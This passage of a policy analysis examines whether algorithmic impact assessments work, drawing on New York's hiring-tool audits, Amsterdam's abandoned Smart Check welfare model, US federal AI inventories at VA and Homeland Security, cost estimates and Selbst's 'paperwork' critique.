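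The 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because an employer needs an audit only if its tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the employer decides whether it does. Outsiders cannot tell a company that has wrongly exempted itself from one that uses no such tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The US federal problem is similar, except that federal agencies must at least list their systems.

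An audit of the city's enforcement, published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025, suggested that many violations had gone unnoticed. The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them.

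### Evidence of effects

An assessment's effect on the people who complete it is the easiest to study. For *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), Nari Johnson and Hoda Heidari ran a classroom exercise with 38 university students. Teams took on roles such as product manager and used one of three existing templates to assess one of two imagined generative AI systems. Questionnaires before and after the exercise gave preliminary evidence that it changed how some students saw the risks and how much responsibility they assigned to AI experts. The students also criticised the templates and doubted that the exercise could foresee every harm.

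No group had the hour's discussion about risk without the template, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. Students, unlike product managers, also have no launch date to meet, so a product manager may recognise the same risk and still approve the product.

The Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), developed at Utrecht University, is a structured discussion among managers, lawyers, data specialists and others. *FRAIA in Action* (2024) collects lessons from 15 Dutch public bodies that piloted it with outside facilitators. The pilots show that public bodies can use the method on real projects, but there was no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the method improved those projects.

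In one well-documented case, an evaluation before full deployment stopped a system. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the city tested the model for bias and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who opposed it. An early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality too often, and the developers corrected it. In a live pilot in 2023, the corrected model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The city then abandoned it, apparently because of the pilot results, so the case is better evidence for testing than for questionnaires.

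US agencies also withdrew systems around their deadline. Besides the cases at Labor and VA, ICE retired "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely people awaiting immigration decisions were to disappear. The timing suggests the rules had some effect, but ICE may have dropped the tool because it worked badly. VA told Military Times that it discontinues any high-impact use it cannot bring into compliance, but it does not explain in its inventory why it retired particular systems.

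The best available comparison is again at VA. The department classed Ambient AI Scribe, which drafts notes from conversations between clinicians and patients, as high-impact, so it had to have testing before deployment and human oversight. The chat tools that staff used for similar notes did not have to meet those requirements. The category therefore affected which safeguards VA required. VA OIG found that VA had no way to identify AI-written notes in its safety reports, so it is unknown whether patients suffered fewer errors.

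None of this shows that assessments reduce harm. A convincing study would follow similar systems with and without an assessment and count the wrongful decisions or injuries. Canada's scoring thresholds could in principle make such a study possible, since projects just above and just below a threshold may be much alike but face different duties. But with 22 published assessments, very few projects would be near any threshold, and a department can adjust its answers to get the level it prefers.

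### What an assessment costs

Most published cost figures are forecasts that officials made before a law took effect. When it proposed the AI Act in 2021, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification would cost the developer another €3,000 to €7,500, and human oversight would cost the user €5,000 to €8,000 a year. These sums exclude the fundamental rights impact assessment, which legislators added later. The Commission estimated in 2012 that data protection impact assessments would cost from €14,000 for a small one to €149,000 for a large one.

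The hospital group can estimate its own costs. If six team members each spend eight days on the assessment and an outside reviewer spends 15, the work takes 63 days and costs €31,500 at €500 a day. If two analysts then each check 200 alerts a month, at five minutes per alert, monitoring takes 400 hours a year, or 50 working days. Monitoring that single indicator costs almost as much every year as the original assessment, so a group that budgets only for the document will probably stop measuring.

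### The paperwork criticism

Andrew Selbst, a law professor, gives the fullest explanation of why assessments might turn into paperwork. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), he writes that assessments are meant to make developers consider harms early, while they can still change the design, and to create a record that regulators and the public can learn from.

Selbst expects companies to weaken the first aim, though not necessarily in bad faith. A rule requiring a company to consider social harm is vague, so lawyers and compliance staff, who focus on avoiding liability and delay, translate it into procedures the company can complete. Over time, regulators and courts may come to accept those procedures as compliance, whether or not they prevent harm. An engineer who raises a risk then adds paperwork and delays the launch, and nobody gets credit for preventing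 an injury.

The VA inspectors found incentives of this kind in a public body. Under the White House memorandum, agencies must both manage risk and remove unnecessary bureaucracy. One VA AI leader interpreted the memorandum as a directive to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", according to U.S. Medicine. The inspectors concluded that leaders' emphasis on reducing barriers had influenced their oversight decisions and led to insufficient risk management, FedScoop reported. The chat tools never entered the process that required a form.

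Defenders reply first that an assessment can still improve a design if it starts early. Fenwick McKelvey, a Canadian communications researcher whom Borthwick interviewed, argued that it can help designers consider a technology's social effects. He added that companies could benefit too, because a product designed without regard for the setting where people will use it may meet opposition later. This is plausible, and Amsterdam's developers did change their model after testing it. But a completed form rarely shows what the design would have been without the assessment, so the evidence consists mainly of individual cases.

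A stronger reply is that even an assessment done reluctantly leaves a record. Creating that record is Selbst's second aim, which he considers more achievable because it does not require companies to comply wholeheartedly. The immigration lawyer William Tao told Kaye that published assessments are the main public source of information about the automated systems his clients face. In the United States, Froude could challenge the classification of the border towers because Homeland Security had to publish its reason. Such records are useful to critics as long as the agency cannot quietly delete them.

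The third reply is that enforcement can change the incentives. A duty achieves little when the authority seldom finds violations, as in New York and in Canada's early years. Inspectors who can examine internal documents have had more effect. After the VA inspectors sent a preliminary warning in January 2026, the department increased communication between its patient safety centre and its AI teams, and began work on a way for staff to report safety problems involving AI. These procedural changes were modest, but they began within months and addressed a specific weakness.

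Quality may also improve with practice. Benoit Deshaies, an official who helps oversee Canada's process, told Kaye that the assessments had improved over five years. Early ones often came from IT departments, whose staff may know little about law or social effects. Deshaies has an interest in the process succeeding, so an outside comparison of early and recent assessments would be more persuasive.

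### What a security operator can publish

The record argument depends on publishing the record, which is harder for a security tool because intruders can read it too. CISA's list shows how much an operator can safely disclose. For each use, the agency describes the purpose, the kind of data, the general AI technique, the stage of development and what analysts do with the output. It omits detection thresholds and the attacks its tools miss. It also omits error rates, though the public could learn much more about the risk from them.

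The hospital group could divide its information like this:

| Information | Public | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's purpose, what it may disconnect in general terms, and how to regain access | Yes | Yes |
| Wrongful isolations and account locks each year, and the longest time to reverse one | Yes | Yes, with case records |
| Differences between staff groups | Yes, if nobody can identify individuals | Yes |
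| Residual risk to patients, and who accepted it | Summary | Full statement |
| Detection rates for each kind of attack | No | Yes |
| Alert thresholds and the devices that the tool never isolates | No | On the group's premises |
| Names of staff in alerts | No | Only for a complaint or an investigation |

A nurse or a patient learns a lot from knowing that the tool wrongly locked out 14 nurses last year, while an intruder gains almost nothing. Whether to publish the product's name is harder to decide, because attackers could use it to choose what to study, but other hospitals could use it to compare their experience. Purchasing records often reveal the name anyway, and VA published the name of its Forescout tool.

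Results are more useful to readers than assurances, a standard GAO officials described to Military Times as "Show me, don't just tell me." Homeland Security's updated entry on monitoring for Mobile Fortify reads, "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but gives no results, according to EconoTimes. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department has not met even the minimal transparency standards set by the current administration.

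An operator should publish how many systems or sections it has withheld and on what legal ground, and an outside authority should be able to read the withheld material. Otherwise the public cannot tell whether an omission is justified, as with the 66 uses missing from Homeland Security's public list. For a voluntary assessment like the hospital's, there may be no AI regulator with a duty to read the confidential part. The group could give that part to the independent reviewer and publish the reviewer's signed statement of what they examined and whether the public summary is accurate.
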